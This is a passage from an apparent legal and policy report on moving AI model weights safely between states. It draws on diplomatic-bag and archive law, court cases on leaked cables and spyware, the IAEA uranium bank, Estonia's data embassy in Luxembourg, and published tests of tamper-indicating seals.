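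Commercial flights do not need special permission from each government for each trip, so a courier on one attracts less attention, but governments can still interfere with them. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius land in Minsk, where police arrested a dissident journalist. If a courier had been on board, Article 40 would have protected the bag because it arrived by force majeure, but the courier would have had to rely on Belarus to respect that protection.

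### American military cargo in Argentina

In February 2011 a U.S. Air Force transport plane landed in Buenos Aires with equipment for a course that American instructors were to give Argentine police. Argentina had agreed to the visit. Customs officials compared the cargo with the list they had received and seized items they said were not on it, including weapons, medicines and communications equipment. The foreign minister, Héctor Timerman, went to the airport to oversee the inspection.

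The United States called the course routine, said that any discrepancies were minor and demanded its property back. Argentina kept the equipment for about four months and returned it in June. Argentina was the destination, not a transit state, but a country where the plane stopped to refuel could have made the same complaint about an inaccurate list if the crew had unloaded anything there.

Argentina opened the American cargo even though it traveled on a military plane with the host government's consent and belonged to a far more powerful state. Permission to land covers the aircraft and whatever the two governments have agreed it may bring. A beneficiary that sends its own plane should therefore also put the drive in a properly marked diplomatic bag. Customs would then have no list of contents to check against, and the ban on opening the bag would still apply after it left the aircraft.

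## Electronic communications in court rulings and expert opinion

A custodian could avoid airports, customs officers and armed police by sending the weights over a network. But the data would pass through cables and equipment that other people control, and any of them could copy it without interrupting the transfer. The VCDR protects electronic messages, though not as diplomatic bags, and the protection depends on who sends a message, who receives it and where the copies are stored.

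### Bag, correspondence or archive

A diplomatic bag consists of packages with visible external marks, so even an encrypted file sent through a cable cannot be one. Such a file could still be part of a mission's official correspondence or archives.

| | Diplomatic bag | Official correspondence | Archives and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCDR provision | Article 27(3) and (4) | Article 27(2) | Article 24 |
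| What it covers | Marked packages | All correspondence relating to the mission and its functions | The mission's records |
| External marks | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Protection | No opening or detention | Inviolable | Inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be" |
| Could a file on a network qualify? | No | Yes, depending on the sender and recipient | Yes, if the mission controls access to it |

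Dominelli (2021) points out in *Internet and eDiplomacy* that there is no requirement for marks. This suits electronic messages but makes violations easier to excuse. A customs officer who cuts open a sealed bag knows whose it is, but an intelligence agency that copies everything passing through a cable can claim it did not know that some of the data came from an embassy.

Article 24 has the broader wording. The 1961 conference added "wherever they may be" at France's suggestion, to protect archives in their own right and not just as part of an embassy's furniture. According to Denza's *Inviolability of the Archives*, the conference added "at any time" so that the protection would continue if the two states broke off relations or went to war.

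Article 27(2) does not include the words "wherever they may be". Dominelli reports that some scholars nevertheless extend its protection to letters that go astray, because correspondence is closely tied to archives.

### A leaked cable in the British courts

The fullest judicial discussion of electronic embassy documents is in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, in the early 1970s. In 2010 it created a marine reserve around the islands and banned commercial fishing there. Bancoult, who chaired a group of exiled islanders, argued that Britain's real motive was to make their return impracticable.

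His main evidence was a cable that the American embassy in London had apparently sent to Washington in May 2009, after a meeting with British officials. According to the cable, one of the officials said a marine park would in effect end the islanders' resettlement claims. WikiLeaks obtained the cable and two British newspapers published it. The British government argued that using it in court would violate the embassy's archives.

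The UK Supreme Court agreed with the government that a host state's courts may not normally use a mission's confidential documents as evidence, even if a private person took them without the host government's involvement. It rejected the lawyer F. A. Mann's view that inviolability means only freedom from official interference, which the Court of Appeal had preferred. The House of Lords had also rejected this view in the Tin Council litigation of the 1980s.

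But all seven judges considered this cable admissible. The government could not show that the cable had leaked from the embassy in London rather than from the State Department or another office that had received a copy. Most of the judges also reasoned that the cable was by then public, so there was no confidentiality left to protect. Bancoult still lost the appeal, because five of the judges thought the cable would not have changed the outcome.

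Lord Sumption's test for what belongs to a mission's archive is the most useful part of the judgment for a beneficiary of AI weights. He accepted that electronic files can qualify, and held that this depends on whether the mission's staff control access to them, either directly or through conditions they attach when sending a file to another part of their government. A file's origin and content are irrelevant, so a document from an outsider gets the same protection once the mission controls access to it.

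This test is easier to meet than the one for the contents of a diplomatic bag. Weights on the embassy's own computers would probably be part of its archive whatever the beneficiary planned to do with them. Denza, in a passage the court quoted, thinks that Article 24 covers "all physical items storing information". That clearly includes a drive, even if a host objects that a trillion model parameters are not a "document" in any normal sense.

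The law is less clear once the embassy sends the file on. Lord Sumption did not decide which conditions would keep a document under the mission's control. Lady Hale thought that a diplomatic message could not lose its protection simply by leaving the mission, and that restrictions such as a secrecy marking should count as control. An embassy that forwards weights should therefore attach written limits on who may open and copy them.

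Dominelli finds the control test hard to reconcile with the words "wherever they may be". He also objects that the exception for public documents comes from English law on confidential information, which makes it less persuasive in other countries. He adds that the exception may leave a loophole, because a host government could steal an embassy's files and publish them, and private litigants might then be able to use them in the host country's courts. In 2016, Spain's Supreme Court refused to consider a newspaper's report of leaked American cables, partly because it regarded the cables as illegally obtained evidence. But the court relied on Spanish rules of evidence, not on the VCDR.

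An older exception should worry a beneficiary more. In the 1940s, a Quebec court let prosecutors use papers a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, partly because it held that a state's right to preserve itself came first. Lord Mance called that decision controversial but left room for similarly extraordinary cases. A host state that considered the released model a threat to its security would surely cite the Quebec decision.

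The Bancoult ruling also concerns only what a British court may accept as evidence. In *The Protection of Diplomatic Correspondence in the Digital Age*, Labat and Burke discuss the related question of whether international courts should admit material obtained in breach of the VCDR. Neither question matters much to a government that has secretly copied a model, because it would want to run the model and would have no reason to submit it as evidence.

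### The raid on Timor-Leste's lawyer

On December 3, 2013, Australia's security intelligence agency, ASIO, searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who advised Timor-Leste and seized documents and electronic data. The two countries were then in arbitration over a treaty on the Timor Sea. Timor-Leste challenged the seizure at the International Court of Justice and asked for urgent interim measures.

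The office was not an embassy, so Timor-Leste argued more broadly that a sovereign state's documents and data are inviolable. Australia replied that no general principle makes state papers and property inviolable. It added that any right to confidential legal advice has exceptions, including for crime and threats to national security.

In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the International Court of Justice found only that Timor-Leste had a "plausible" right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers about arbitration and negotiations, which might follow from the equality of states. It did not rule on the broader argument. By twelve votes to four, it ordered Australia to keep the seized material sealed and to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. By fifteen to one, it ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's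 communications with its lawyers, with only the judge Australia had appointed for the case dissenting.

The final hearing was due to start that September, but the parties postponed it to seek a settlement, according to LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia*. Australia returned the material in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the court never decided whether state papers are inviolable outside an embassy.

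Like the lawyer's office, a custodian's vault is private premises in one country holding data that another country has a claim to. A reluctant host could argue, as Australia did, that a foreign government's entitlement to the weights does not in itself give them special protection. The right that the court found plausible would not help much, since it covers legal advice and not AI models.

The International Court of Justice's reasoning about harm is more helpful. The court said a breach of confidentiality "may not be capable of remedy or reparation", which is also true of copied weights. Australia's Attorney-General had promised that nobody involved in the Timor Sea disputes would see the material, but had reserved the right to use it for national security. The court presumed he would keep his word and still thought the exception left too great a risk. A beneficiary should be equally wary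 of a host that promises not to examine the weights except for national security reasons.

The case also shows roughly how quickly a court can act. Timor-Leste filed its request two weeks after the raid, and the court's president wrote to Australia the next day asking it to do nothing that might prejudice Timor-Leste's rights. The Attorney-General then told ASIO to keep the material sealed, although officers had already looked briefly at some of the papers during the search. The formal order came three months after the raid, which would be far too late to protect an unencrypted drive unless the host had voluntarily held off examining it.

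The court could hear the request only because both states had already accepted its jurisdiction. Many states have not, so the agreement that sets up the custodian should name a court or tribunal with the power to order the host to seal and return anything it seizes.

### Where the experts agree

The best-known expert work on the subject is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 book on how international law applies to cyber operations. Jensen (2018) describes it as the views of a group of experts brought together by the CCDCOE, a cyber defense center in Estonia, after a major cyber incident there in 2007. The manual is not binding on governments. The CCDCOE also backs the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online guide that summarizes the manual and the positions of individual states.

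The experts agree that a mission's correspondence is inviolable in electronic form as well as on paper, according to CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*. The guide also treats the main rules of the VCDR as customary law.

Austria set out a detailed official position in April 2024. It considers a mission's electronic archives and correspondence inviolable wherever they are, and says that a host state may not remotely access computers inside an embassy without express consent. On this view, a police officer who hacks into an embassy's computers from outside breaks the same rule as one who enters the building without consent. Austria also thinks a host state that learns of a cyberattack on an embassy in its territory must take appropriate steps to protect the embassy.

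Dominelli likewise thinks that servers inside an embassy have both physical and "virtual" inviolability. He is more doubtful about services a government uses on a private company's website, because the company sets the terms and can close the account. For example, he concludes that the "virtual embassies" some countries have opened on social media do not count as diplomatic premises.

### Spying by third states

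According to the CCDCOE, the Tallinn Manual experts could not agree whether all states, or only the receiving state, must respect embassy data on private servers. *Immunity in cyberspace*, published in the diplomat Antony Stokes's newsletter Ambassador at Large (2026), describes a broader disagreement over how far, if at all, inviolability extends to electronic archives outside the mission. The difference matters to a beneficiary because, on the CCDCOE's account, at least the receiving state must respect the data.

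In *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, Moulin argues that the VCDR's ban on spying on a mission's documents and correspondence applies only between the sending and receiving states. Article 40(3) forbids third states to spy on diplomatic data in transit, but in his reading it leaves them free to spy on data stored on a computer.

The wording of Article 40(3) supports Moulin, because it mentions correspondence and bags in transit but not archives. However, Article 24 does not specify which states it binds, and Lord Sumption wrote in Bancoult that it gives archives a status that holds against everyone. But Sumption was discussing leaks by private persons and the duties of the host state's courts, so his statement is weak authority on foreign intelligence agencies. Moulin is probably right about what the treaty clearly forbids, and a beneficiary should not count on protection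 beyond that.

The distinction between transit and storage is hard to apply to a network. People often send a large file by uploading it to a server, where it stays until the recipient downloads it. If the file counts as stored data during that time, a third state could lawfully copy it from the server, although copying it during the upload or download would break the rule. That would be strange, since a diplomatic bag left overnight in an airport storeroom is still in transit. A file awaiting download should have the same protection, but it would be safer not to leave one on a server at all.

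It is also unclear whether the transit rule covers a state that taps an undersea cable far from its own shores. Article 40 begins with diplomats who pass through a third state's territory, which suggests that the whole article applies only to transit through territory. But the paragraph on messages does not repeat that condition. A beneficiary may not know which states to ask for a promise, because internet traffic can cross several countries and change route without warning.

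### Why constant spying has not changed the law

Governments often spy on embassies, but the CCDCOE guide says this has not changed the law against it, because the victims regularly condemn the spying and the states responsible do not offer a legal justification. Customary law changes when states act differently and also claim a right to do so, as some have done with scanning diplomatic bags.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Silence is not an admission, because a government that refuses to confirm or deny an operation has no occasion to explain what it thinks the law is. Governments that protest the bugging of their own embassies may well be bugging those of other countries. The ban therefore remains a rule that a victim can invoke, but those it protects have little reason to expect that nobody will try to intercept their data.

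Courts have occasionally enforced it. Lord Sumption mentions a 1990 decision in which Germany's Federal Court applied a similar principle to evidence from phone taps that breached the consular convention. But that case, like Bancoult, was about evidence.

### The spyware cases of 2026

Stokes observes that courts have now tested state immunity in cyberspace but not diplomatic immunity. He was writing about *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi and another*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in July 2026. Two Bahraini activists in London sued Bahrain, saying that its agents had infected their laptops with spyware, read their files and switched on their microphones and cameras. Bahrain claimed immunity.

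British law makes an exception to state immunity for personal injury caused by an act in the United Kingdom. Bahrain argued that its agents would have been acting abroad. The Supreme Court held by three votes to two that manipulating a computer in Britain is an act in Britain even if the person doing it is abroad, as CMS's *State immunity and remote cyber operations* explains. At least one of the dissenting judges thought that the ruling departed from European and United Nations conventions on immunity. The court did not decide whether the hacking took place, because the appeal was argued on assumed facts, according to Solicitor News' *Supreme Court rejects Bahrain’s immunity appeal in UK spyware harassment case*.

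Lawfare reports that the High Court also ruled in 2026 for Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in Britain who accused Saudi Arabia of infecting his phone. The judgment was the first successful one of its kind in Britain, but Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case by then.

These rulings would help a custodian only a little. The British exception covers personal injury and damage to tangible property, and copying weights normally causes neither. The reasoning about location is more promising. If hacking takes place where the computer is, a foreign state that copies weights from the vault is acting on the host's territory, and the host can complain that the hackers violated its sovereignty. This doesn't help the custodian if the host did the copying or welcomed it.

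The activists learned of the alleged surveillance only in 2014, from material that WikiLeaks and the group Bahrain Watch had published. Almost twelve years later, they had won the right to a trial. If a beneficiary depended on such a leak to discover a theft, the stolen model would probably be obsolete before any court ruled on the theft.

### Sending the weights by network

The simplest network delivery, in which the custodian sends the file straight to a ministry in the beneficiary's capital, has the weakest legal protection. Because no mission takes part, the file is neither a mission's correspondence nor part of its archive. Article 40(3) also mentions "other official communications", but the beneficiary would struggle to argue that this phrase includes a file from an outside custodian.

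Sending the file through the beneficiary's embassy in the host state is better, but it creates two transfers with different protection. The first is from the custodian to the embassy. The definition of official correspondence seems broad enough to include messages from outsiders that relate to the mission's work, but Dominelli reads the Bancoult judgment as limiting Article 27(2) to messages between a mission and its own ministry or other missions. If that reading is right, the first transfer has no diplomatic protection, even over a few miles of cable.

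The host could partly fill this gap by making the custodian's own archives inviolable. Britain did this for the Tin Council, giving its official archives the same protection as an embassy's. The weights would then be protected in the vault and once the embassy controlled them, with some doubt about their protection in transit. Embassy staff could avoid this doubt by carrying the weights from the vault on a drive in a diplomatic bag and loading them onto the embassy's computers themselves.

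The second transfer, from the embassy to its government, has the best claim to protection. Article 27 was written to protect messages from a mission to its own capital, and the mission may send them in code. The host could still object, as it might to weights in a bag, that the mission is only forwarding freight, and the same written agreement could settle the objection.

A copy on a commercial server is harder to classify. If the embassy rents the storage and only its staff can open the file, the file is probably part of the embassy's archive under Lord Sumption's test. If the custodian puts the file in its own account and sends the beneficiary a link, the copy probably does not qualify, because the embassy never controls it. Even in the first case, a third state might not have to respect the file's status, because the experts disagree about private servers. The embassy should therefore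 send the file directly from its own machines to the ministry's.

The host can also obstruct a delivery made over a network. Cutting off the embassy's connection to stop the transfer would violate its right to free communication, but offering it only a slow connection might not, since Dominelli lists a mission's right to adequate internet access as an open question. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer. The embassy would probably need the host's consent to bypass the local cables with its own satellite link, because the VCDR requires consent for wireless transmitters.

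Interception is the harder problem because it may leave no trace at either end. Someone can copy data from a cable without interrupting the transfer, but anyone who opens a bag has to deal with the seals and explain the delay.

If the beneficiary later found its model running on another government's computers, it would still have to prove where the copy came from. In Bancoult, the British government could not show which American office had leaked one cable, even though the text was public. The beneficiary would have to rule out a leak from the developer, the custodian and its own ministry before it could blame the host or a transit state. The Quebec court's presumption that documents coming from an embassy are diplomatic would not help, because it does not identify who copied them.

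## Arrangements already in use for uranium, state data and missile records

The general treaties would give a custodian of AI weights little protection for what it needs to move. The IAEA had a similar problem with uranium, as did Estonia with government data. Both negotiated special agreements with the countries whose territory they needed to use, and the texts are detailed enough to borrow from.

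### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The closest existing equivalent to a custodian of AI weights is the IAEA's uranium bank, a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in northeastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA keeps up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, the basic ingredient of fuel for most nuclear power reactors. A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get uranium anywhere else. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the stock is enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times.

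The IAEA's uranium bank took nine years to set up. According to the IAEA, its governing board authorized the bank in December 2010, Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July, and the two sides signed a host agreement in August 2015. The uranium arrived in October and December 2019. Donors pledged about $150 million, and Kazakhstan charges one euro a year for storage. If an agreement on AI weights took even half as long, a model chosen at the start would be obsolete by the end, so the states would have to settle the legal terms before choosing one.

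JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, lists the conditions for a sale. The IAEA's Director General has to confirm that the buying country's uranium supply has stopped, that it cannot buy more on the market or from another government, and that it is complying with a comprehensive inspection agreement. The IAEA's latest inspection report must have found no diversion of nuclear material in the country, and no inspection problem may be pending before the board. The Director General then reports to the board, apparently without needing its vote. This is a sensible model for releasing weights, because it relies mostly on findings that inspectors make anyway, and rival governments cannot simply outvote the applicant.

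### What Kazakhstan agreed to

The full host agreement is in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Under Article IV the uranium belongs to the IAEA, although a Kazakh company operates the warehouse. Nobody may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it, or interfere with it in any other way, whether through legislation or the acts of officials and courts. Hungary's parliament passed a law to hold on to Oschadbank's cash and gold, and a clause like this would have made that a breach of treaty.

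The bank is also inviolable. Officials and plant staff need the Director General's consent to enter, except for regulatory inspections, the plant's contracted work, and actual or threatened emergencies. The operator must record each of these entries and report it to the IAEA, which may also install its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

The exceptions do little harm for uranium, because the 90 tonnes fill 60 steel cylinders, each holding about a tonne and a half, and an inspector can't walk out with one. But an inspector left alone with an unencrypted drive could copy it, and the log would record only that someone had entered. An agreement on weights could drop the safety inspections, since a drive is not radioactive, and require one of the custodian's staff to accompany anyone who enters in an emergency.

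Article VI exempts the IAEA's property from export bans and restrictions. A beneficiary of weights would badly want the same promise from a host that might later ban exports of advanced models. In return, the IAEA must give Kazakhstan a list of the items at least 90 days before a shipment, and details of the transport and border crossing at least 30 days before. Three months' notice is tolerable for reactor fuel, because reactors refuel only every year or two, but it would be far too long for a model needed in an emergency. It would also give anyone who saw the paperwork time to prepare an interception.

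Article VIII lets the IAEA send official communications by courier or in sealed bags, with the same privileges as diplomatic couriers and bags. A single clause could therefore give a custodian its own bag in the host state. The clause should name drives containing weights, to prevent an argument over whether they are communications.

### Crossing Russia and China

Kazakhstan has no ocean coast, so uranium going from the bank to a distant customer has to cross at least one other country. The IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia in June 2015 and China in April 2017. When the Russian agreement was signed, the IAEA announced that Russia had agreed to ensure safe and secure transit to and from the bank. That agreement has no end date and puts Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, in charge of carrying it out, according to the summary titled *Agreement between the Government of the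 Russian Federation* in FAOLEX, a United Nations legal database.

The Chinese agreement bars any interference with the cargo, explicitly including the removal of IAEA seals (full text in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *中华人民共和国政府和国际原子能机构关于经中华人民共和国领土过境运输往来于设在哈萨克斯坦共和国的国际原子能机构低浓铀银行的低浓铀的协定*, 2021). China must also make timely arrangements for each crossing and exempt the cargo from duties, prohibitions and restrictions.

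The sender still needs approval from China's nuclear safety regulator and other authorities. The agreement sets no deadline for their decision and does not list the grounds on which they may refuse. A regulator that opposed a shipment could keep asking for more documents until the buyer gave up. The IAEA could argue that this violated China's duty to cooperate, but the agreement provides only for consultation between the two sides, so no tribunal would decide the dispute.

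China's atomic energy authority also chooses the carrier. The IAEA must sign a contract with that company and pay all the costs. In Russia the carrier is Tenex, a Rosatom subsidiary, which signed its contract in September 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. NS Energy reports that Tenex handles all the logistics on Russian territory. A company chosen by the transit state therefore holds the cargo from border to border.

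This arrangement is reasonable for uranium, which needs licensed containers and a train, but it would be bad for weights because the company's government could have the drive for days. The custodian or the beneficiary should insist that its own courier stay with the drive.

The Russian route worked in 2019, when uranium from the French company Orano went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. The trip took more than four weeks, and IAEA experts checked the 32 cylinders in Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, sent the other 28 cylinders by train after a Russian plant had enriched the uranium.

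### No withdrawals so far

No country appears to have drawn on the bank. The plant's operator said nobody had requested the uranium since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. There is no sign of a request since that statement.

This limits what a custodian of weights can learn from the bank. Marta Ferrari, who was in charge of the project during the 2019 shipments, told Jawerth that the first shipment gave the IAEA confidence that it could use the same route to supply a country. But that shipment was going into the bank, and every government on the route supported it. A country is most likely to need the bank when it has quarreled with a major supplier, and Russia is one of the largest. Nobody has tried the hard case, which is a shipment across Russia to a country that Russia has just cut off.

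The 2019 route also looks less dependable in 2026. Many Western shipping lines stopped calling at Russian ports after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kazatomprom sends some of its ordinary uranium west across the Caspian Sea and through Azerbaijan and Georgia, but the IAEA has announced transit agreements for the bank only with Russia and China. Both agreements still seem to be in force. The Chinese route avoids Russia, but neither of the 2019 deliveries used it.

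The host agreement seems set to renew when its first ten-year term ends in January 2027. Renewal is automatic unless one side gave notice a year before, and neither side appears to have done so. In May 2026 the head of the IAEA said that Kazakhstan was also willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

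A custodian of weights can avoid some of these problems by choosing a host with direct flights to every beneficiary. It could also rehearse the entire procedure every year with a drive full of random numbers, for the price of a plane ticket, to find out which officials cause problems. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* describes a safety and security review of the uranium bank by three IAEA staff and three outside experts, but a practice delivery would be expensive because it would mean sending tonnes of uranium abroad.

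### Cylinders can be counted

The bank's customers must accept conditions that last after delivery. According to JAEA, they pay to replace the uranium they take and may use it only as fuel for power reactors. They may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

Inspectors can check whether a country has passed on its uranium by counting, weighing and sampling the cylinders. If the country secretly gave five cylinders to a neighbor, its stock would be five short. States could also ban a beneficiary from passing on AI weights, but they would have no comparable way to detect a breach, because a beneficiary that gave a neighbor a copy would still have its own.

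### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

Estonia's arrangement is a closer comparison because it protects data. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) explains that many of the Estonian state's records exist only in digital form. Large cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made the government worry about losing its servers in a war. It therefore stored copies of the records in Luxembourg, in what Euronews (2019) describes as a room full of servers with no ambassador or diplomatic mission.

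Before that, Estonian diplomats carried hard drives of important state data to embassies abroad, according to *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026). This would be the closest precedent for a courier carrying weights, though the weights would travel in the opposite direction, back to the home country. Allan mentions the practice only in passing and dates the data embassy to 2015, two years before the treaty, so the details may not be reliable.

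The treaty is Estonia and Luxembourg's *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, signed in June 2017. In the preamble the two governments declared that the VCDR "is not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data and information systems. The VCDR protects diplomatic missions, and a leased room in a data center is not one. Four articles do most of the work:

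- Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorized representative, although Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or a similar emergency.
- Article 5 gives the equipment and software licenses that Estonia has put there immunity from every form of legal process.
- Article 6 treats all the data that Estonia stores there as its archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may use encryption and diplomatic couriers. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the center's communications or compromise their secrecy, and this protection extends to storage devices such as tapes and optical disks.
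- Article 10 lets either side end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and controls who may collect the data afterward.

Article 6 avoids the arguments that a drive of weights would cause under the VCDR, because the two governments have agreed on whether a database is a document and whether a disk is official correspondence. A host state and a beneficiary that made a similar agreement for weights should add the VCDR's words "wherever they may be", which the Luxembourg agreement leaves out of its protection for archives. Without those words, a host could argue that the protection applies only inside the premises.

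The handover rule is worth copying too. Once the agreement has ended, Luxembourg may give the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If it can't identify that person, it must protect the archives as well as it protects its own, and release them only to a legal representative of Estonia. The drafters were presumably thinking of an occupation. A custodian of weights could face a similar choice after a coup if two delegations each claimed to represent the beneficiary.

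The agreement does not specify how Luxembourg should recognize the right delegation, so in practice Luxembourg would decide unless Estonia took the dispute to arbitration. A custodian could reduce this risk by having the beneficiary name several authorized people in advance.

The agreements also differ in how much time and legal recourse they leave when a host or transit state changes its mind:

| Agreement | Warning before a shipment | Disputes | How it can end |
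|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan and the IAEA | 90 days for the contents, 30 for the route | Three arbitrators | Every ten years with a year's notice, a year after notice of a serious breach, or by mutual consent |
| China and the IAEA | Three months | Consultation only | Two years after either side gives notice |
| Estonia and Luxembourg | None specified | Three arbitrators | Two years after either side gives notice |

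A notice period helps a custodian of weights more than it helps the IAEA. Moving 90 tonnes of uranium out of Kazakhstan could easily take months. If a host gave two years' notice that it was ending an agreement on weights, the custodian could move its drives to another country the same week, provided the host kept its promises in the meantime.

### The way home from Luxembourg

In the 2017 agreement, Luxembourg promised to treat the data center's communications like a mission's, but the agreement binds only Estonia and Luxembourg. Luxembourg is landlocked, so a courier taking a drive out of the data center would have to cross or fly over Belgium, France or Germany. The VCDR's transit rule may not help there, because the data center is not a mission. Estonia would be safer sending the drive home through one of its embassies.

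The Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* wrongly describes the data centers as sovereign territory of the country that owns the data, and wrongly says the same of embassies. An embassy stands on the territory of the receiving state, even though that state may not enter it. The 2017 agreement transfers no territory, and its Article 8 applies Luxembourg's law where international and European law leave gaps.

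The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa calls the arrangement a one-off bilateral regime in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Rachovitsa looks for the duties of other states in diplomatic law, the laws of war and the principle of sovereignty. The need to combine three bodies of law suggests that none settles the matter alone, and a custodian should not rely on any of them at a foreign airport.

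Estonia also owned its data from the start and still controls the encryption and decides who has access, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026). A beneficiary of weights would have no such control before they were released to it. A clause that protected only the beneficiary's archives might therefore not cover the weights while they were in the vault.

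The uranium agreement solves this by protecting the IAEA's own property. An agreement on weights could combine the two approaches by protecting the drive as the custodian's property until the release and as the beneficiary's archive afterwards. If ownership changed only when the drive reached the embassy, there would be a dispute about who owned it on the way.

### Later data embassies and AI

Monaco signed a similar but more limited agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not a state, also has an agreement with Luxembourg that protects its premises, archives and property there. This suggests that a custodian set up by several governments as a private foundation might be able to get similar protection.

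Some Gulf states have tried to attract foreign data with domestic laws. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign countries apply their own law to approved cloud services in Bahrain, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 with three kinds of hub. A private hub would operate exclusively under a guest country's law. An extended hub would let an operator host data for itself or its users under that law. A virtual hub would let a service provider host a customer's data under the law of a foreign state the customer chose.

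These laws offer weaker protection than a treaty, because the legislature can repeal them without giving a foreign government two years' notice. Even if a beneficiary's weights were protected from local law while on a server in Bahrain, Bahrain could still invoke its reservation to the VCDR and open the diplomatic bag carrying them home.

Governments and companies have begun to extend the idea to AI. In January 2026 India and the United Arab Emirates told their officials to explore "digital embassies" in each other's territory, but did not agree to establish them, according to LatestLY's *India, UAE to Explore Possibility of Establishing Digital Embassies*. Computer Weekly describes a similar scheme from the Emirati company G42, in which agreements between governments would keep AI systems in several countries subject to the customer's national law.

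In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* set out a framework for negotiating such deals. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the framework calls for end-to-end encryption with no keys held by intermediaries, a log of every access request, and a documented exit plan. The framework is not binding, but a custodian could use it as a checklist. The Tony Blair Institute adds that governments should agree in advance on what activates an arrangement and test it under realistic stress.

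None of these schemes is a treaty for delivering AI weights. Most are for running models abroad, which would avoid moving the weights. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* criticizes the data embassy approach as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control, and points out that even Estonia relied on private companies such as Microsoft and Dell EMC for technical help.

Drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and a treaty between a host state and a guest state would not have stopped them. A custodian can guard against destruction by keeping a second copy in another country. For AI weights, reliance on outside technicians is a more serious weakness, because diplomatic immunity does not stop an engineer with a password from copying them.

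### Missile-test recordings

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave each other sensitive data on physical media for years. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements of how it is performing. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side had to leave most of these signals unencrypted so that the other could listen. Distant receivers could miss part of a flight, so the testing side also handed over tapes and the information needed to interpret them. New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, limited the exchange to recordings of no more than five launches a year from each side, and each side chose which of its own launches to share.

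Weights need interpretation too. A file of a trillion numbers is of little use without the software to run it and a description of how the model's parts fit together. The custodian should store both with the weights and test all three together.

The Americans and Russians could also compare a tape with the signals they had picked up themselves, which made it risky to hand over a doctored recording. A beneficiary of weights has no independent signal to check the file against, so it needs to obtain a fingerprint of the correct file before the crisis.

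In most other ways the missile exchange was easier. The tapes passed between the two governments that had made the bargain, without a custodian, and each side was giving its data to the adversary it would normally have kept them from. Copying a model's weights gives a country the model itself, whereas copying a tape would have given a third country only some information about a missile.

The exchange also depended on both sides continuing to share, since each would want the other's next recordings. Even so, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A host state that releases a model once may expect nothing more from the beneficiary, so it has even less reason to keep cooperating after relations worsen.

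## Seals, encryption and divided keys in technical tests

If a government on the route ignores the law, only the safeguards sent with the weights protect them. A seal can show that someone has opened the package, and encryption can make the contents useless to whoever opened it.

### How quickly testers defeat seals

Diplomatic law treats a seal as one of the marks of a diplomatic bag, while engineers call it a tamper-indicating device. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, a study of seals for nuclear inspections, explains that such devices alert the owner to tampering but do not block access.

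A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent more than a decade testing seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, covers the team's work on 94 designs, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and three electronic seals. Testers counted a seal as defeated if they reached whatever it protected without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would detect. They defeated all 94 and demonstrated 132 ways of doing so.

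| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per defeat | 4.3 minutes | 3 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $0.15 | $750 |

The times are for one well-practiced person working alone. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added less than a second to the average time.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals. The team defeated every seal, and the high-tech ones were no harder to defeat than many of the simple ones. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) put the totals at 393 attacks and 244 seals. More than half of those seals were in critical use, and about 19% were used for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material.

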